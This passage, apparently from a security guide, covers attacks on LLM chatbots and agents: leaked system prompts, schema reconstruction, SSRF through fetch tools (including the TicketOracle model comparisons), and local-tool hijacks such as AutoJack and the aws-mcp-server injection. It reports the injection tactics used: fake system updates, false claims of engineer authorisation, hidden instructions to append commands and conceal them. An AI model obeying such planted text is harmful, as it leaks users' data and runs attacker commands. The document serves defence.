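He would not need to try them all. If the shop had issued 200,000 of the million numbers at random, one guess in five would return a real customer. If it had issued them in sequence, he could place an order and count backwards from his own number, and nearly every guess would succeed.

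A limit on the number of questions would slow this down, but it would not protect the customer who ordered just before the attacker. The application has to check ownership, and it can do so in the lookup:

```sql
SELECT status, delivery_date FROM orders
WHERE order_id = $1 AND customer_id = $2;
```

The model supplies the order number, and the application takes the customer number from the login session. For customers without an account, the shop could email a one-time code to the address on the order.

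This fault recurs in shop chatbots. *TRA-2026-35* (2026), by the security company Tenable, describes a case in Yuma AI's Chat AI, a chatbot that several online shops use. Anyone could get a customer's purchases and delivery address without logging in, by giving an order number or the customer's email address, which is hardly secret. Tenable listed no known solution.

*As Strong As Your Weakest Parameter*, by another security company, Praetorian, describes a similar fault in a chatbot whose developers had tried to prevent prompt injection. They had added a filter for malicious messages and a system prompt that told the model to protect sensitive information. Users had to log in, but each request also contained an `account_id`, and these IDs were sequential. Praetorian's testers logged in once, tried the numbers from 1 to 57, and received summaries of many other people's conversations, some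 with names.

The model refused direct requests for the conversation history but complied when the testers asked it to analyse the user's questions and quote them as evidence. A stricter model might have refused that too, but the application should never have given the model another person's conversations. As in the order lookup, the server could have taken the account number from the login instead of the request.

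#### Longer identifiers

To prevent guessing, many developers replace short numbers with UUIDs, which are standard 128-bit identifiers. The random version has 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, too many to try. Some other versions include their creation time, so an attacker can predict part of them. The IETF's *RFC 9562* (2024), the internet standard that defines UUIDs, says that applications must not use them as "identifiers whose mere possession grants access".

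That rule still matters when identifiers are random, because guessing is only one way to obtain one. People share links, and the addresses remain in logs and browser histories. An attacker may also already know the identifier because it is his own.

Quarkslab's *From Prompt to Pwned* describes a medical chatbot that stored each conversation at an address ending in its ID. The server did not check who owned a conversation, so any logged-in user with the address could open it. The chatbot also had a flaw that let model output run as a script in the browser. An attacker could plant a script in one of his own conversations and send the link to a doctor or an administrator, whose session would run the script when they opened it. A longer ID would not have prevented this, but an ownership check would have stopped the doctor from opening the attacker's conversation. An administrator who reviews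 flagged conversations might still have opened it, so the chatbot also needed to display model output as plain text.

### The system prompt as a hiding place

Some developers put a password, a customer's credit limit or a list of user roles in the system prompt, which users cannot see, and tell the model to keep it confidential. Recent experiments suggest that most models fail to keep such information confidential.

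Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, gave each of 363 models a system prompt with a secret 16-character code to protect. An AI agent, guided by a human researcher, then tried to talk each model into revealing the code, and about eight in ten did. In 170 of the successful attacks, the agent switched to a language other than English, most often French. *Just Ask* (2026), another study of prompt extraction from leading models, concludes that current technology cannot keep a prompt secret.

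*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026), however, finds that existing attacks recover less of a prompt when it is long and highly structured, as in many commercial products, or when the attacker sees only part of the output. This helps a company hide the exact wording of its instructions from competitors, but it offers less protection for a password in the prompt, because the attacker needs only that line.

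An attacker may not have to ask the model for its system prompt. The debug page revealed one through a web error. In a study of chatbot plugins for websites, Landerer, Martinez and colleagues found three plugins, used on more than 500 sites, that exposed their system prompts.

A hidden prompt also fails if users can add to it. The server behind a chatbot usually doesn't remember the conversation, so something has to resend the earlier messages each time. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) examines eight plugins, used by 8,000 websites, that leave this to the visitor's browser and don't check whether the history is genuine. A visitor can alter the request to include things the chatbot never said. In seven of the eight, he can also insert messages labelled as coming from the system, which the model treats as further instructions from the developer. Web developers have made the same mistake for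 decades with hidden form fields, which MITRE gives as an example of reliance on obscurity. The page doesn't display these fields, but the browser sends them, and the user controls the browser. The plugin's server could prevent the forgery by storing the history itself.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025) advises developers to treat the system prompt as neither a secret nor a security control, and argues that the leak itself is usually not the real problem. In one example, a bank's chatbot has a prompt that limits customers' transfers to $5,000 a day. If the limit exists only in the prompt, a customer who learns of it can try to get the model to ignore it. If the bank's payment system enforces the limit, the bank could safely make it public.

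OWASP adds that attackers who haven't seen a prompt can still work out many of its rules by using the chatbot and noting what it refuses. It recommends keeping credentials in systems that the model cannot access directly. The shop's `sales_total` function works this way, because the application holds the database password and never passes it to the model.

### Reconstructing a hidden database schema

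Developers may also hope to hide table and column names. In the Lisbon study, the attacker asked the chatbot for them. In *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities*, Klisura and Rios (2024) studied whether an attacker could reconstruct a schema from the SQL that a model writes. They assumed that the attacker cannot query the database directly but can see the generated queries, which many tools for analysts display so that users can check them.

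The attacker first sends a mix of database questions and random characters, then gives the replies to a second model, GPT-4, which guesses the tables and columns. If a reply contains `SELECT name FROM students`, there is a table of students with a column for names, and probably a table of courses. GPT-4 then writes 30 new questions to test and extend the guess, such as which courses the students take. Finally, it assembles a schema from all the replies.

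Klisura and Rios tested this on two public collections of databases and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of guessed names that are correct with the share of real names that the attack finds. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction. They also tried random characters without any questions. In another test, they told the model to answer "N/A" to nonsense and to any request for information about the schema. The table gives the scores for table names in Spider, a collection of 200 databases.

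| Model | Full attack | Full attack, with protective instruction | Random characters only | Random characters only, with protective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.973 | 0.772 | 0.652 | 0.014 |
| Llama 2 | 0.978 | 0.904 | 0.893 | 0.502 |
| Llama 3 | 0.852 | 0.796 | 0.536 | 0.480 |

Without the instruction, even meaningless input revealed many table names, because the models tended to respond with a query, and a query has to name a table. The instruction almost eliminated these leaks for GPT-4. It was much less effective against the full attack, and it is hard to see how it could do more, because a question about which courses students take is a legitimate use of the system, and the correct answer contains the table names.

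Column names were harder to recover. In BIRD, a more realistic collection, the full attack on GPT-4 scored only 0.352 for columns matched to the right tables, although this rose to 0.601 when the attacker began with 300 inputs instead of 50. The databases were also small, averaging five to seven tables, while a large company's may have hundreds or thousands. The models are old, but a better model would probably not stop the leak, because it comes more from the task than from any weakness in the model.

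Klisura and Rios recommend showing the model only the parts of the schema that the user is allowed to use. The model then cannot reveal the name of a payroll table to a warehouse worker, however he words his questions. The application has to build a different prompt for each kind of user, which takes some work. Developers who already use restricted database roles have most of the information they need, because the permissions that limit what a query can read also determine which tables belong in the prompt. If a table name does leak, those permissions still prevent the user from querying the table.

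## Trusting requests from inside the network: the TicketOracle experiment

Lilli's unprotected endpoints were on the public internet, where anyone who learned an address could use it. Companies also run services that outsiders can't connect to even with the address, such as a page for managing user accounts that accepts connections only from the company's own machines. Developers often leave such services without a login because they rely on the network to keep strangers out. OWASP (2024) notes that this is common for services on localhost, the loopback address.

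Trusting requests from inside the network works only if no machine there makes requests for outsiders, and an assistant that fetches web addresses may well do so. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, the application mentioned earlier, to measure how often seven models would pass an outsider's request to a service the outsider could not reach directly.

### How a stranger's request comes from inside

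In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send a request to a place the attacker cannot reach directly. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* gives the example of a website that fetches an image from any address a visitor supplies. An attacker supplies the address of an administration page on the company's internal network, and the server fetches the page and sends back its contents.

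The company's outer firewall does not block the attack because the attacker's message is ordinary traffic to a public website and the request to the internal page starts behind the firewall.

An assistant with a URL-fetching tool is in the same position as the image fetcher because its tool calls run on the application's own server. An internal service that trusts this server will therefore accept a request that a stranger typed into the chat window.

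### One tool that fetched anything

TicketOracle is a mock site for concerts, with ticket prices and reviews. It runs as two programs on one machine. The public application provides the chat window and the event data. The administrative service holds users' addresses and phone numbers and can create and delete users and events. It listens only on the loopback address, so no other machine can connect to it, and requires no login.

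The assistant has a single tool, `fetch_event_data`. Despite its name, the tool accepts any URL, requests it and returns the reply, cut off at a fixed length. When a customer asks what a Metallica ticket costs, the model is supposed to supply the URL of that event's data.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian assume an attacker who can chat with the assistant and post text about an event. He has no password, but he knows that the assistant can fetch URLs, and he can guess conventional names for administrative pages. He supplies the target address in every attack, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would find an internal service on its own.

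He has four direct attacks and one indirect one:

- **Port probing:** The assistant tries to contact a particular port (a numbered connection point) on its own machine, and the attacker learns from the answer whether a program is listening there.
- **Data leak:** The assistant fetches the list of users and repeats their details in the chat.
- **Deletion:** The assistant fetches an address that deletes a user or an event, and reports the confirmation.
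- **Blind deletion:** The address deletes a user but returns an empty reply.
- **Planted review:** The attacker hides an instruction in a concert review, and the model reads it when another customer asks about the concert.

The deletions also depended on a second design fault, because TicketOracle's administrative service deletes accounts in response to GET requests. Browsers send GET requests to load pages, and web standards reserve GET for requests that change nothing. The tool can send only GET requests, so if the service had required a different kind for deletions, the tool could have leaked the user list but not deleted any accounts.

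### What seven models did

The researchers ran each attack ten times against each model in April 2026, and the table shows how many attempts succeeded. The last column is for a version the researchers call "hardened", which has stricter instructions.

| Model | Port probing | Data leak | Deletion | Blind deletion | Planted review | Planted review, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
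| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was the same for every model, so a company with this design could become exposed by switching to a cheaper model. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt, although ten failures don't rule out a later success. GPT-oss never leaked the user list but carried out the deletion every time.

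Telling the model to ignore earlier rules, as in the Lisbon study, no longer worked reliably on the newer models. In the published deletion example, the attacker instead claims that TicketOracle's engineers have authorised full access for maintenance.

The researchers measured success in two ways, which makes the numbers less precise than they look. For the blind attack, they checked an audit log for the request. For the other attacks, they counted a success only if the assistant made the request and repeated the result in the chat, so a deletion that it carried out but did not mention would count as a failure.

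The ten trials also took place in one conversation, and the application sent the model all the earlier messages each time, so every prompt after the first included the model's own earlier compliance or refusals. Claude's refusals of port probing shrank from long explanations to almost single words. A score of ten out of ten is therefore weaker evidence than ten successes in separate conversations would be.

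### An allow-list that existed only in the prompt

For the hardened version, the researchers added an allow-list of URL patterns and event names to the system prompt and told the model to refuse anything else. The tool's code did not enforce the list, so it would still have fetched any address the model supplied.

All seven models then refused all four direct attacks because they followed the instruction. The model was the only component that read the list, so Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cannot be right that the list catches forbidden URLs before the model's reasoning can act on them.

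After the hardening, the planted review's success fell from 5 out of 10 trials to 0 against GPT-oss but rose from 6 to 10 against Llama 3.3. The researchers conclude that the hardening amplified the attack on Llama, but their data do not establish this, because they had also rewritten the review to pose as a system update and claim that the administrative address was now on the allow-list. The extra successes may have come from the new review, the new rules or chance. Even if the trials had been independent, a gap this large would appear by chance about 9% of the time.

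The result does show that text in a review can make a model disregard a written allow-list, much as the Lisbon researchers got their chatbot to disregard its written rules. If the list had been in the tool's code, no review could have added an address to it.

In the published example, a customer asks what people are saying about the Metallica concert. The assistant mentions the pyrotechnics and the sound quality, then starts listing the addresses and phone numbers of six administrative users. An answer to another customer doesn't help the attacker, but he could ask the same innocent question himself and get the data that the hardened assistant would refuse to fetch for him directly.

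### The Librarian

The researchers made TicketOracle vulnerable on purpose, but The Librarian, a commercial AI assistant that manages people's email, calendars and documents, had a similar weakness. The security company Mindgard tested it in October 2025 and describes the results in *TheLibrarian.io's AI Security Is Checked Out, and Their Disclosure Response Is Overdue*. The official record is *The Librarian does not secure its interface* (2026), from the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates reports of vulnerabilities.

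The Librarian had a tool named `web_fetch` for reading public web pages. The model refused to fetch a page from localhost, but it accepted the same address in another notation. An address such as 127.0.0.1 is one large number, split into four parts for readability. Some software also accepts the number in other forms, as The Librarian's did.

During the test, the company replaced the tool with one that rejected the unusual notation. The new tool checked the name in the URL but not the IP address it pointed to. Anyone who owns a public domain name can point it to a private address, and Mindgard used domains set up this way to get in again.

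The testers reached three kinds of internal service. One was the cloud's metadata service, which provides a rented machine with its own configuration details and normally cannot be reached from other machines. Another was a console that listed the programs running on the backend and had controls for stopping them and reading their logs. The testers also found login pages for Adminer, a database administration tool, in a 2021 version with known vulnerabilities.

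Mindgard did not try to log in to the database, so the test does not show that an attacker could have read users' emails. The database page asked for a password, but the console opened without one, presumably because its developers expected only insiders to reach it.

The company told the CERT Coordination Center that it had replaced the tool in October and that an outside service now fetched web pages. If that service runs on its own network, this is a good fix, because a request for a private address can no longer reach The Librarian's machines.

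### Credentials from a cloud's metadata service

On many clouds, the metadata service also gives the machine temporary credentials, so its programs can use the customer's storage and databases without a stored password. An attacker who gets these credentials through SSRF has the same cloud permissions as the machine.

Cloud providers protect the service to different degrees. According to Mindgard, DigitalOcean and Hetzner, which hosts The Librarian, answer any plain request from the machine. Google and Microsoft's Azure require a particular header, an extra line of information sent with the request. The newer version of Amazon's service requires the program to first obtain a session token with a request other than GET. These measures help because an SSRF attacker often controls only the URL. TicketOracle's tool, for example, could not have added a header.

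ChatGPT has a more flexible tool, which lets users build customised versions of the chatbot and connect them to outside services by supplying a URL. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that the engineer Jacob Krut found a way to use this tool to obtain an access token for the Azure cloud that OpenAI used.

BeyondMachines' *SSRF vulnerability in ChatGPT Custom GPTs Actions exposes Azure cloud infrastructure* explains the method. Krut supplied the address of an outside server, which answered with a redirect, an instruction to look for the page elsewhere. ChatGPT's server followed it to the metadata service. That service required a specific header, which Krut could supply because the feature let users choose the name of the header that carried their API key. He entered these settings himself, so he didn't have to trick a model. OpenAI rated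 the flaw high severity and quickly fixed it.

### How far one request can lead

Attackers who get into a network often move from one machine to the next, which is called lateral movement. NSA's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) describes it as one of their most common techniques. The usual defence is segmentation, which divides a network into parts and controls the traffic between them.

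Suppose a company runs 40 services, including the assistant. On a flat network, the assistant can contact the other 39. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025) describes a traditional data centre like this, where all the servers are in one segment and any compromised machine in the organisation could reach them.

Now suppose that the company lets the assistant contact only three services, for events, prices and reviews. The reviews service may contact two more, which store images and send email. Nothing else on the diagram may start a connection:

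```
assistant --> events
assistant --> prices
assistant --> reviews --> images
                      --> email
```

An attacker can now reach at most five services, three directly and two through the reviews service. To reach the image store, the attacker would have to make the reviews service forward a request, perhaps by exploiting an SSRF flaw in that service. The attempt may fail, but the company should count the image store as reachable unless it can rule out this route.

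Leaving out indirect routes can make the count badly wrong. If the email service is also allowed to contact a monitoring server, and that server is allowed to contact every machine, the assistant has a permitted path to all 39 services, even though its own list still has only three destinations.

Shared credentials create further routes that no network diagram shows. If, for example, the reviews service uses the same database password as payroll, an attacker who finds that password could log in to payroll from any machine that can connect to it, such as an employee's laptop that he already controls. A token from a metadata service can be even easier to use, because cloud storage usually accepts requests from the public internet. The attacker may be able to use the token from his own computer without crossing the company's network. A useful count of the assistant's reach therefore includes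 every service that its own credentials would open, and every service that would open to the credentials of the services it can reach.

### Building the URL in code

TicketOracle's model never needed to choose a URL, because the site has a known set of events. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application build the address from a validated event identifier, which might look like this:

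```python
BASE = "http://192.168.10.74:5000/events/"

def fetch_event_data(event_id):
    if event_id not in current_event_ids():
        raise ValueError("unknown event")
    return requests.get(BASE + event_id,
                        allow_redirects=False, timeout=5)
```

Here `current_event_ids` reads the list of events from the database. The model supplies only a name such as `metallica`. If a planted review makes it supply the administrative service's address instead, the function finds no event with that name and sends no request. This would have stopped all five attacks on all seven models. The review could still make the assistant give a false answer about the concert.

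A research assistant can't work this way, because it has to read pages that no developer listed in advance. Its fetch tool should accept only public addresses, but checking this is harder than it sounds. *Mitigating SSRF in 2023* (Include Security, 2023) gives an example of code that looks up the address behind a name, compares it with a short blocklist and then fetches the page. Even a perfect blocklist would not make this code safe, because the code may contact a different address from the one it checked.

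The table lists the main ways past such a check, including the two that worked on The Librarian.

| Way past the check | Why it works | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual notation | The check does not recognise the internal address | Convert the address to standard form first |
| Misleading name | A public name points to an internal address | Check the address behind the name |
| Redirect | A public page sends the tool on to an internal one | Refuse redirects, or check each new address |
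| Changing name (DNS rebinding) | The name points to a public address during the check and an internal one during the request | Connect to the address that passed the check |
| Disagreement between parsers | The checking and fetching code read different hosts in the same URL | Use one parser for both |

Redirects, which Krut used against ChatGPT, are easy to overlook. Corgea's *DeepSeek TUI has SSRF via HTTP Redirect Bypass in fetch_url Tool* describes the same oversight in an AI coding program. Instructions hidden in a file or web page could make the model fetch an attacker's address, which would then redirect the tool to a cloud metadata service.

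A check that accepts only public addresses is also safer than one that rejects private addresses. Most clouds put their metadata service at 169.254.169.254, but Alibaba's is at 100.100.100.200, according to Mindgard. Python's standard address library classes Alibaba's address as neither private nor globally reachable. A tool that rejects only private addresses would therefore let it through, while a tool that accepts only globally reachable addresses would reject it.

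### Limiting outgoing traffic

The application's checks may have gaps, so the network should also restrict outgoing requests. Under a deny-by-default rule, the assistant's server can contact only destinations on an allow-list, whatever URL the model supplies. OWASP's *A10 2021 Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2021) recommends such rules for internal traffic and advises putting URL-fetching functions on a separate network.

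The rule must be somewhere the traffic passes through. A firewall between machines would not have protected TicketOracle, because a request to the loopback address never leaves the machine. The company would need a firewall on the machine itself, or it could move the assistant to a separate machine or container, where the loopback address reaches only the assistant's own programs. An agent on a developer's laptop raises the same problem.

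INCIBE's *CVE-2025-69222* (2026) describes a version of LibreChat, an open-source alternative to ChatGPT, that by default did not restrict which services its agents could contact. The agents could reach internal components, including the document-search service in the standard installation.

Limits on outgoing requests can also keep stolen data from leaving. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Anthropic's fetch tool that extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic responded by preventing the tool from following links in the pages it fetched. OpenAI now offers a Lockdown Mode that limits outgoing requests for the same purpose. This mode reduces what an attacker can take but does not stop the model from reading a planted instruction.

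### A login for internal services

A login would have made TicketOracle's administrative service much safer. The assistant could still have found the open ports, but it could not have read the user list or deleted users. The general principle, which Rose describes in *Zero Trust Architecture*, is to protect each resource directly, because network location is no longer the main part of its security.

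The fetch tool must not have the administrator's credentials, or it would use them for the attacker, much as the coding assistant in the Supabase demonstration used a developer's rights for a customer. When an administrator needs the assistant's help, the application can send the administrator's own login with the request so the service can check what that person is allowed to do.

OWASP has moved towards treating SSRF as a failure of this kind. Its 2021 list of the ten main web risks included SSRF as a separate entry. The 2025 draft made it part of Broken Access Control, the top category, according to SecurityWeek's *Two New Web Application Risk Categories Added to OWASP Top 10* (2025).

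OWASP also advises against sending raw replies back to users. This can limit a data leak, but it would not have prevented TicketOracle's blind deletion, which worked without any reply.

### Why companies keep flat networks

A flat network is easier to run. Forty services have 40 × 39 = 1,560 possible one-way connections between them, and a company that wants to permit only the necessary ones has to identify them first. Older systems often have connections that nobody wrote down. If the company overlooks one and blocks it, the monthly invoices may fail to go out, whereas an attack may never come. The rules also need maintenance, and OWASP advises giving each one an owner and a plan for reviewing and retiring it. CISA concedes that a few large segments are "simpler to manage" than many small ones.

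CISA recommends proceeding in stages. The company chooses one system, identifies everything it depends on, writes the rules and tests them before moving on to the next. During the test, the rules can run in a permissive mode that logs forbidden connections without blocking them, so a forgotten connection doesn't cause a breakdown. The test should last long enough to include jobs that run only at the end of the month.

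Companies that want a model to copy can use NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, which describes example systems that the US standards agency built with 24 collaborators. A complete redesign is probably a large project, given how many collaborators were involved.

The practical objections are reasonable for a whole network but weak for an assistant that reads strangers' text. In the example of 40 services, the company needs to identify only three necessary connections, and a mistake would probably break only the chatbot. After this first step, the assistant could still reach the other services indirectly through the events, prices and reviews services, which remain on the flat network. But an attacker would need a second flaw, in one of those three services, whereas previously a chat message could have been enough. The company can restrict those three next.

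## Trusting the local machine: AutoJack and the AWS tool server

TicketOracle's assistant could reach a loopback-only service because both ran on the same machine. Developers' laptops often have the same arrangement, but with a more powerful service. Tools for building agents usually run on the developer's computer, and some start other programs on request.

The same laptop also runs programs that handle outside content, such as a web browser, a coding assistant or an agent that reads web pages. Any of these can connect to a local tool that has no login.

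Microsoft described an attack of this kind, AutoJack, in June 2026. It targeted AutoGen Studio, the visual front end to AutoGen, Microsoft Research's framework for teams of agents. When an agent opened a web page, the page started a program on the developer's computer.

### Three shortcuts in AutoGen Studio

AutoGen Studio runs as a small web server on the developer's machine, and the developer uses it through a browser. One part of it connects agents to MCP servers. Programs reach this part over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so both sides can send messages at any time.

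According to Microsoft, AutoGen Studio checked the origin of each WebSocket connection, which is the address of the site whose page opened it. It accepted only `http://127.0.0.1` and `http://localhost`, two ways of writing the loopback address. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading data from another, but MITRE notes that this protection does not cover WebSockets. Without an origin check, any website open in the developer's browser could connect to AutoGen Studio.

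AutoGen Studio also has an optional login, for example through GitHub. Code called middleware checks the login before a request reaches the code that handles it. The middleware skipped every address that began with `/api/mcp`, with a comment that these routes "were intended to do their own checks". That plan made sense because this kind of middleware can't control the opening of a WebSocket as it controls an ordinary request, but nobody wrote the check for the MCP route. Even with the login turned on and working in the rest of the application, the MCP route accepted connections from anyone.

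The remaining weakness was in how AutoGen Studio started MCP servers. An application that uses a local MCP server usually has to start it, so it needs to know which program to run. The example in AutoGen's guide starts a web-browsing server, and as settings it would look like this:

```json
{"command": "npx", "args": ["@playwright/mcp@latest"]}
```

AutoGen Studio read such settings from a parameter in the WebSocket's address and started whatever program they named, without checking that it was an MCP server or that the developer had chosen it. Microsoft does not explain this design, but trying any MCP server without registering it first is convenient in a tool for experiments.

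Microsoft calls each of these bugs "a reasonable shortcut in a research-grade prototype". The project's own page, Microsoft's *AutoGen Studio*, warns that the program is not ready for production and tells developers to add their own authentication to anything they deploy. Together, the shortcuts allowed the following attack:

1. A developer runs AutoGen Studio and, on the same machine, an agent that summarises web pages.
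2. The agent receives the address of the attacker's page. A user may paste it in, or a comment on a news site may contain an instruction that sends the agent there.
3. The agent's browser loads the page and runs its script. The script opens a WebSocket to AutoGen Studio, with the name of a program in the address.
4. AutoGen Studio accepts the origin, asks for no login and starts the program under the developer's account.

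In Microsoft's demonstration, the program was the Windows calculator, as in its earlier demonstration on Semantic Kernel, and it appeared within seconds. The browser's restrictions on what a page may do to the computer didn't prevent this because AutoGen Studio, not the browser, had started the calculator.

If a user asks for a summary of the attacker's page, the browser runs the page's script while loading it, before the model reads the page. The attack therefore works even if the model refuses every hidden instruction. Microsoft says its own prompt injection filter may catch an instruction that sends the agent to the page but cannot stop the page's script.

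### What an origin check can establish

An origin check works against a malicious page in a person's browser because the browser, not the page, reports the origin. *Browsers and origins*, part of the manual for the NATS messaging system, explains that a page on one site cannot pretend to come from another. If a developer opens a malicious site, the browser reports that site's address and AutoGen Studio refuses the connection.

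Programs other than browsers write their own headers. The WebSocket standard, as quoted in CodeGuru's *WebSockets Meets Security*, warns that such a program "can provide any arbitrary origin string". If injected text causes an agent with a code-running tool to run a short script, the script can send `http://localhost` as its origin and pass the check.

Microsoft goes further and says that anything the agent's browser loads "inherits the localhost identity". This part of the explanation has a gap, because the origin depends on where the page came from, not on which machine runs the browser or who controls it. If the agent's browser loads a page from the attacker's site, it should report that site as the origin, just as a person's browser would, and AutoGen Studio should refuse it.

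Microsoft does not explain why the server accepted its test page's connection. It ran the whole demonstration on one computer, so the page itself may have come from a localhost address. Or the MCP route may never have applied the list of origins. Microsoft classifies the weakness as "Missing Origin Validation in WebSockets", a category for servers that do not properly check where a connection comes from. If the route did not apply the list, any website in the developer's ordinary browser could have carried out the attack without an agent.

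An agent makes a localhost origin easier to obtain because an attacker can tell it which pages to open. Developers often run unfinished websites on their own machines, and one of these might run a stranger's text as code, which would give that script a localhost origin. Microsoft's published list of allowed origins specifies no port, so AutoGen Studio would presumably have accepted requests from a page served by any program on the laptop.

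Even a correct origin check establishes only which site a page came from. It cannot establish that the developer asked for the connection.

### The fix, and who had the flawed code

The maintainers changed the code on 11 March 2026. An application must now send the settings in a separate request, and AutoGen Studio stores them under a random identifier. The WebSocket's address contains only this identifier, which works once. AutoGen Studio rejects unrecognised identifiers. The maintainers also removed the MCP route from the middleware's exceptions, so the login now covers it.

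A web address can therefore no longer specify which program to start. But the login protects only developers who turn it on, and Microsoft does not mention a list of permitted programs in its description of the fix. With the login off, a script on the same machine that can send both requests could probably still start any program.

Few people seem to have had the vulnerable version. Microsoft inspected all 55 Python files in version 0.4.2.2, the stable release on PyPI (the public Python package index), and found no MCP route. It concluded that the flaw never reached PyPI and affected only people who built AutoGen Studio from the development branch before the fix.

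That conclusion is slightly too strong. The Hacker News (2026) found the unprotected route in both pre-releases it downloaded from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. Python's installer skips pre-releases unless the user asks for one, so an ordinary installation was safe. Anyone who had chosen a pre-release had to build the corrected version from source, because PyPI still had no package with the fix in June. Microsoft reported no real attacks.

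### OpenClaw and the developer's own browser

A few months earlier, a flaw in OpenClaw, a more widely used program, had shown that an attacker may not need an agent's browser. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on people's computers and connects to their messages, calendars and development tools. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the project gained over 100,000 GitHub stars in five days, and that any website an OpenClaw user visited could take control of the agent.

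OpenClaw receives its commands through a gateway, a WebSocket server on the loopback address. The gateway required a password or a long random token and limited how fast outsiders could guess. Privacy Guides' *“ClawJacked” Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Take Control of OpenClaw* (2026) explains that the gateway did not apply the same limits to local connections. A script on a web page could therefore try hundreds of passwords a second. At 200 a second, it would get through a list of the 10,000 most common passwords in 50 seconds.

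According to Techzine, an attacker who guessed the password could give orders to the agent and its connected devices, some of which could run system commands. Oasis Security (2026) found in a longer paper that in early 2026 Chrome, Edge and most configurations of Firefox let a page connect to localhost in this way without asking the user, while Safari blocked the connection. OpenClaw's developers released a fix on 26 February 2026, the day Oasis Security published its findings.

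An origin check at the gateway would have refused these connections, because they came from ordinary browsers, which truthfully report the site a connection comes from. The random token would also have kept attackers out, because nobody can guess one. The password failed because the developers assumed that a local connection came from the user.

### A command tool that nobody outside could contact

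Unlike AutoGen Studio and OpenClaw, many local MCP servers have no network port, because the application starts the server itself and exchanges text with it directly. A web page can't connect to such a server, but in July 2025 the security company Snyk showed that an attacker could reach one through the model.

The server was `aws-mcp-server`, which lets an assistant run the command-line program for Amazon's cloud, AWS. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists it as an independent developer's project rather than Amazon's, and lists versions before 1.3.0 as affected.

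The server offered the model a tool named `execute_command`, which accepted a command as text. To limit the model to AWS commands, the server checked that the text began with `aws` and did not directly call certain sensitive services. But a single line can contain several operating-system commands joined by separators, and the server ran everything on the line, including any commands after the initial `aws` command.

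Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) describes how an outsider could use this against a developer who works in the code editor Cursor:

1. The attacker publishes a code repository. One file has a comment with an encoded instruction to add an extra command whenever the model calls `execute_command`, and to keep this from the user.
2. The developer downloads the repository and mentions that file by name when asking Cursor's assistant for help. Downloading it was not enough in Snyk's tests, because the file had to enter the prompt.
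3. Later the developer asks for a list of the company's storage folders on AWS. The model writes the correct command and adds the attacker's to the end.
4. Cursor asks the developer to approve the call. It begins as expected, and the developer clicks "yes".
5. The server finds `aws` at the start of the line and runs both commands.

Snyk's extra command only printed the user's name. A real attacker could have taken the developer's login keys and access tokens, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian add that the server's AWS credentials would have given access to cloud data. Snyk reported the flaw, CVE-2025-5277, on 8 April 2025, and the maintainer fixed it on 10 April, after Snyk pointed out that the first fix was incomplete. NVD's *CVE-2025-5277 Detail* (2025) lists Snyk's severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Snyk rated the flaw as exploitable over a network because the attacker's text can come from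 anywhere, even though the server needs no network connection to its client.

In another of Snyk's tests, nobody had to approve anything. A user asked an agent to fetch a web page, which contained a hidden paragraph instructing the model to use a second local server, `markdownify-mcp`, which converts documents to plain text. This server would open any file its account could read. The model used it to read a system file, then sent the contents to the attacker by including them in a web address it fetched. The maintainers accepted Snyk's corrections the day after they received the report.

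### Local files that name programs

AutoGen Studio took the name of a program from a web address. Coding assistants more often take it from a settings file. That file can be unsafe even though it is on the developer's own disk, because its contents may come from a stranger's repository or from a model that has read a stranger's message.

Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, had this weakness in 2026. When a developer opened a downloaded project, the assistant ran the commands named in the project's MCP settings file. The security company Wiz tested the attack and reported "no prompt, no consent, no workspace trust check" (quoted in Hyrax, 2026). The commands had access to the developer's active AWS credentials. Amazon has since fixed the flaw.

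In Cursor, the settings file belonged to the developer, but the assistant could edit it. Aim Security posted a message in a public Slack channel and had the assistant read it. The message prompted the model to "improve" the MCP settings by adding an entry. Cursor saved the suggested edit and immediately started the program named in the entry, even if the developer then rejected the suggestion.

Security tools can have the same flaw. Snyk sells a scanner that inspects MCP settings files for dangers, and Checkmarx found that the scanner ran the programs named in those files. A developer who scanned a suspicious project before using it would have run the attacker's command.

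### Which controls would have worked

AutoJack and the AWS flaw both ended in a command on the developer's machine, but they need different controls.

| Control | AutoJack | AWS tool server |
|---|---|---|
| Login on the local service | Stops the page, which has no credentials | No effect, because Cursor is an authorised user of the server |
| Fixed list of commands | Stops every program not on the list | Stops the added command |
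| Agent and its tools in a virtual machine | Keeps the page away from the laptop's loopback address | Protects the laptop's files, but not the AWS credentials the server needs |

A local service can require a login without much inconvenience. When it starts, it can generate a long random token and save it in a file that only the developer's account can read. The developer's tools send the token with each request. A web page cannot read the file, so it cannot connect. Microsoft also suggests putting AutoGen Studio behind a separate program that requires a login for every address, so that a forgotten route is not left unprotected.

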